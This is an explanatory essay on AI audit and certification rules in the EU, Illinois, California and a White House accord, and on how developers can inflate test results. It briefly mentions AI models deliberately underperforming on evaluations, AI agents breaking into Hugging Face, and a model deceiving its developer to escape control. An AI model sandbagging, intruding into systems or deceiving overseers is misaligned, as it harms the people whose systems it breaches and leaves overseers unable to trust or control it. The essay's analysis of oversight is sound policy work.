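Critics can object that no current test supports certifying an AI system as safe in general. Much of the evidence for this view comes from advocates of auditing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for the most capable systems. Without such criteria, a certifier cannot attest that a system meets specified requirements.

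Better criteria would not be enough. Nobody can draw a fair sample of everything people do with a general-purpose model. Some of the failures that matter most may be extremely rare, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A developer can also change the system the day after the test.

Other industries began certifying products before they had a complete theory of safety, as supporters could point out, but those certificates were narrow. The EPA certified that cars met emissions limits, and even that narrow certificate was wrong for Volkswagen's cars, which exceeded the limits in normal driving. A certifier also can't combine many narrow certificates into a general one if components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

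The objection rules out a general certificate but not certificates for particular uses, such as handling refunds. Auditors of general-purpose models can still report limited findings. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 1 conclusion in which the auditor states that the evaluation lasted three weeks, used only API access, and "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

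## What current laws and audit schemes accept as evidence

None of the main AI laws and audit schemes in the European Union and the United States requires a system to reach a particular score on a named benchmark. Most leave the choice of test to the developer or its auditor. Under several, the auditor checks only whether the company's procedures work as intended, and a company can follow its procedures even when its tests measure the wrong thing.

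| Scheme | Who assesses | What they assess | Tests named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider itself | Its system, documents and quality management | None | Declaration |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | An outside body | Quality management and documents, with its own tests if needed | None | Certificate, then a declaration |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The model and its safeguards | Kinds of test, but no particular benchmark | Report to the EU's AI Office |
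| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Compliance with the law, including the company's own safety framework | None | Public report with redactions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors, some with a state designation | Mainly internal controls | None; auditors propose their own | Report to the company |
| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Whether internal controls work | None | Reports to a board committee |

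### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Before a company (the "provider") puts such a system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. For most of these uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

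Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. The notified body can examine the provider's test data and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. Its certificate lasts up to four years. AI in a product that already needs approval under other EU law generally goes through that product's usual procedure.

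The Act relies on self-assessment because, according to its preamble, existing certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the different risks of AI. Lawmakers therefore limited the certifiers' role, at least at first.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a figure. The provider must use the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and how it measured this. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider therefore sets the pass mark itself, whereas in certification the certifier would set it. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to work with benchmarking and metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

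Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. These are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell behind schedule. Their draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025, and they then aimed to finish the main standards by late 2026.

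The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay because companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Without a standard for measuring accuracy, a provider has considerable freedom to choose a measure that makes its system look good.

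An inflated score could therefore get a hiring tool onto the market. Suppose a provider tests its tool on 1,000 job applications, 300 of which were accidentally included in the training data. The tool judges all 300 correctly and gets 80% of the others right. The provider declares an accuracy of 86%, and nobody outside the company has to check that figure before the tool goes on sale. The overstated figure breaks the Act's accuracy rules, but the provider may not know it is wrong.

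Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which gives a second opportunity to discover the problem. If experts reviewed 1,000 real decisions and found 80% of them correct, the six-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance. Such a review is difficult because an employer can see how the people it hired turned out but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Monitoring that relied only on complaints and on the performance of new employees could miss most wrongful rejections.

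### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.

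The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties, while others must do so another way. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with testing.

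That chapter allows benchmarks but also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. Evaluations must be valid inside and outside the test environment, and the chapter names keeping test data out of training as one way to achieve this. The developer gives the AI Office a report on the model that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of the evidence behind a score.

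The code also covers elicitation, evaluators' attempts to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or more computing time. Developers have to match the resources a realistic wrongdoer would have and the conditions in which people will use the model. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

These rules matter because safety tests can reverse the usual incentive. A developer wants a high score in mathematics but a low one on a test of whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, since a high score may mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. The developer can get a low score without cheating by testing the model with poor tools and a small budget.

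Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early but found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must normally give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, any record of its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. These rules come closer than any of the American schemes to requiring an outside test of the model itself.

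Signatories must keep monitoring the model after release, so a benchmark score alone can't satisfy the code. But the developer still designs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

### Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier model laws in California and New York don't require such audits.

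The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company it covers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests for them and uses outside assessors. From January 2028, the company must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with these rules.

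The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The law doesn't require the auditor to run any particular test. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

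Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains the audit as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. The audit can more easily show that a process ran as intended than that the process detects danger.

Auditors may go further because the section they check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would probably break this rule if it knowingly ran a weak test and presented the result as reassuring, but probably not if it didn't realise the test was weak.

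The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It chooses what to redact, for permitted reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. But another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

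### California

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. The enacted text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. The state approves the auditors but does not endorse any AI system, so designation is closer to accreditation than certification.

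Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. An organisation could propose a contaminated public benchmark, so the scheme's quality will depend on whether the agency rejects such applications. The agency can draw on existing standards and must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have let private organisations certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't settle it.

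The early version would have made a certificate very valuable, which would have given developers more reason to game the tests behind it. The final version gives them less reward for gaming but also less reason to take part. Legislators also dropped a proposal in a later draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, for a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems themselves.

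Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, says in a statement from his office that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. His office describes the voluntary design as flexible. Other governments are considering similar bodies. DLA Piper mentions a Virginia study of the idea and a draft federal bill that would license such organisations and require large developers to hire them.

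California's second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work and from assigning anyone to an audit who held a responsible role in the audited activity at the client within the past 12 months (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

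Two of its requirements are directly relevant to poor tests. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, and the state publishes that explanation, apart from trade secrets. Each audit report must also list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, if the audit's scope included contamination and the auditor could not inspect the training data for test items, the report would have to say so. The report goes to the client, but the law doesn't require the client to publish it.

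### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies commit to four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

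The outside party assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An evaluator could test a model to find this out, but the accord doesn't require it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. The accord leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what the auditor finds.

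The accord's stated reason, as quoted by The Western Journal, is that each company must answer for the safety of its own technology and earn people's trust. The accord accepts that turning the steps into law may make sense later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the audits should make people more confident that the technology would work as intended.

The federal government also wants to see advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with input from technical experts and the public.

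Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as the first of three steps towards controlling the speed of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. These pledges give evaluators no legal right of access, so what they can see depends on each company's terms. To detect gaming, they would need the training data, the results for unreleased versions and complete transcripts, none of which they can get by querying a finished model.

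METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. That amount alone falls within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at AVERI's lowest level. METR's reviewing model also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it may have shared some of the weaknesses it was supposed to find. Evaluators who depend on the company for access and computing power are less independent than a rule about fees would suggest.

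### Checking procedures and checking systems

An audit of procedures can catch some gaming that a test of the finished model would miss. An auditor with inside access can find out whether the company searched its training data for test items, how many versions it tested and which results it left out. Outsiders have struggled to determine any of this from a model's behaviour. The Illinois auditor could demand such records if the company's framework promised those checks.

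An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework can miss flaws in the framework itself. Suppose the framework requires the company to ask each new model 200 biology questions and to add safeguards if it answers more than 60% correctly. A model scores 55%, so the company releases it without the safeguards. With a search tool and more time, the same model would have scored 75%. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework. Under the EU code, the company should have tested the model with the search tool and extra time, because a realistic wrongdoer would have both.

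The White House accord has the same weakness as the Illinois law, because a control can operate as intended and still rely on a bad test. When California designates organisations under SB 813, it must consider how well they assess the risks of a system "in operation". SB 813 could therefore avoid this weakness if the state designates only organisations with sound methods, although covered audits still concern controls.

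Evidence from real use is harder to game, and here the laws differ most. The EU expects providers of high-risk systems to keep measuring performance after sale. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, mostly cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm. These incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected thousands of people, this would fall under post-market monitoring in the EU but would not count as a critical safety incident in Illinois.
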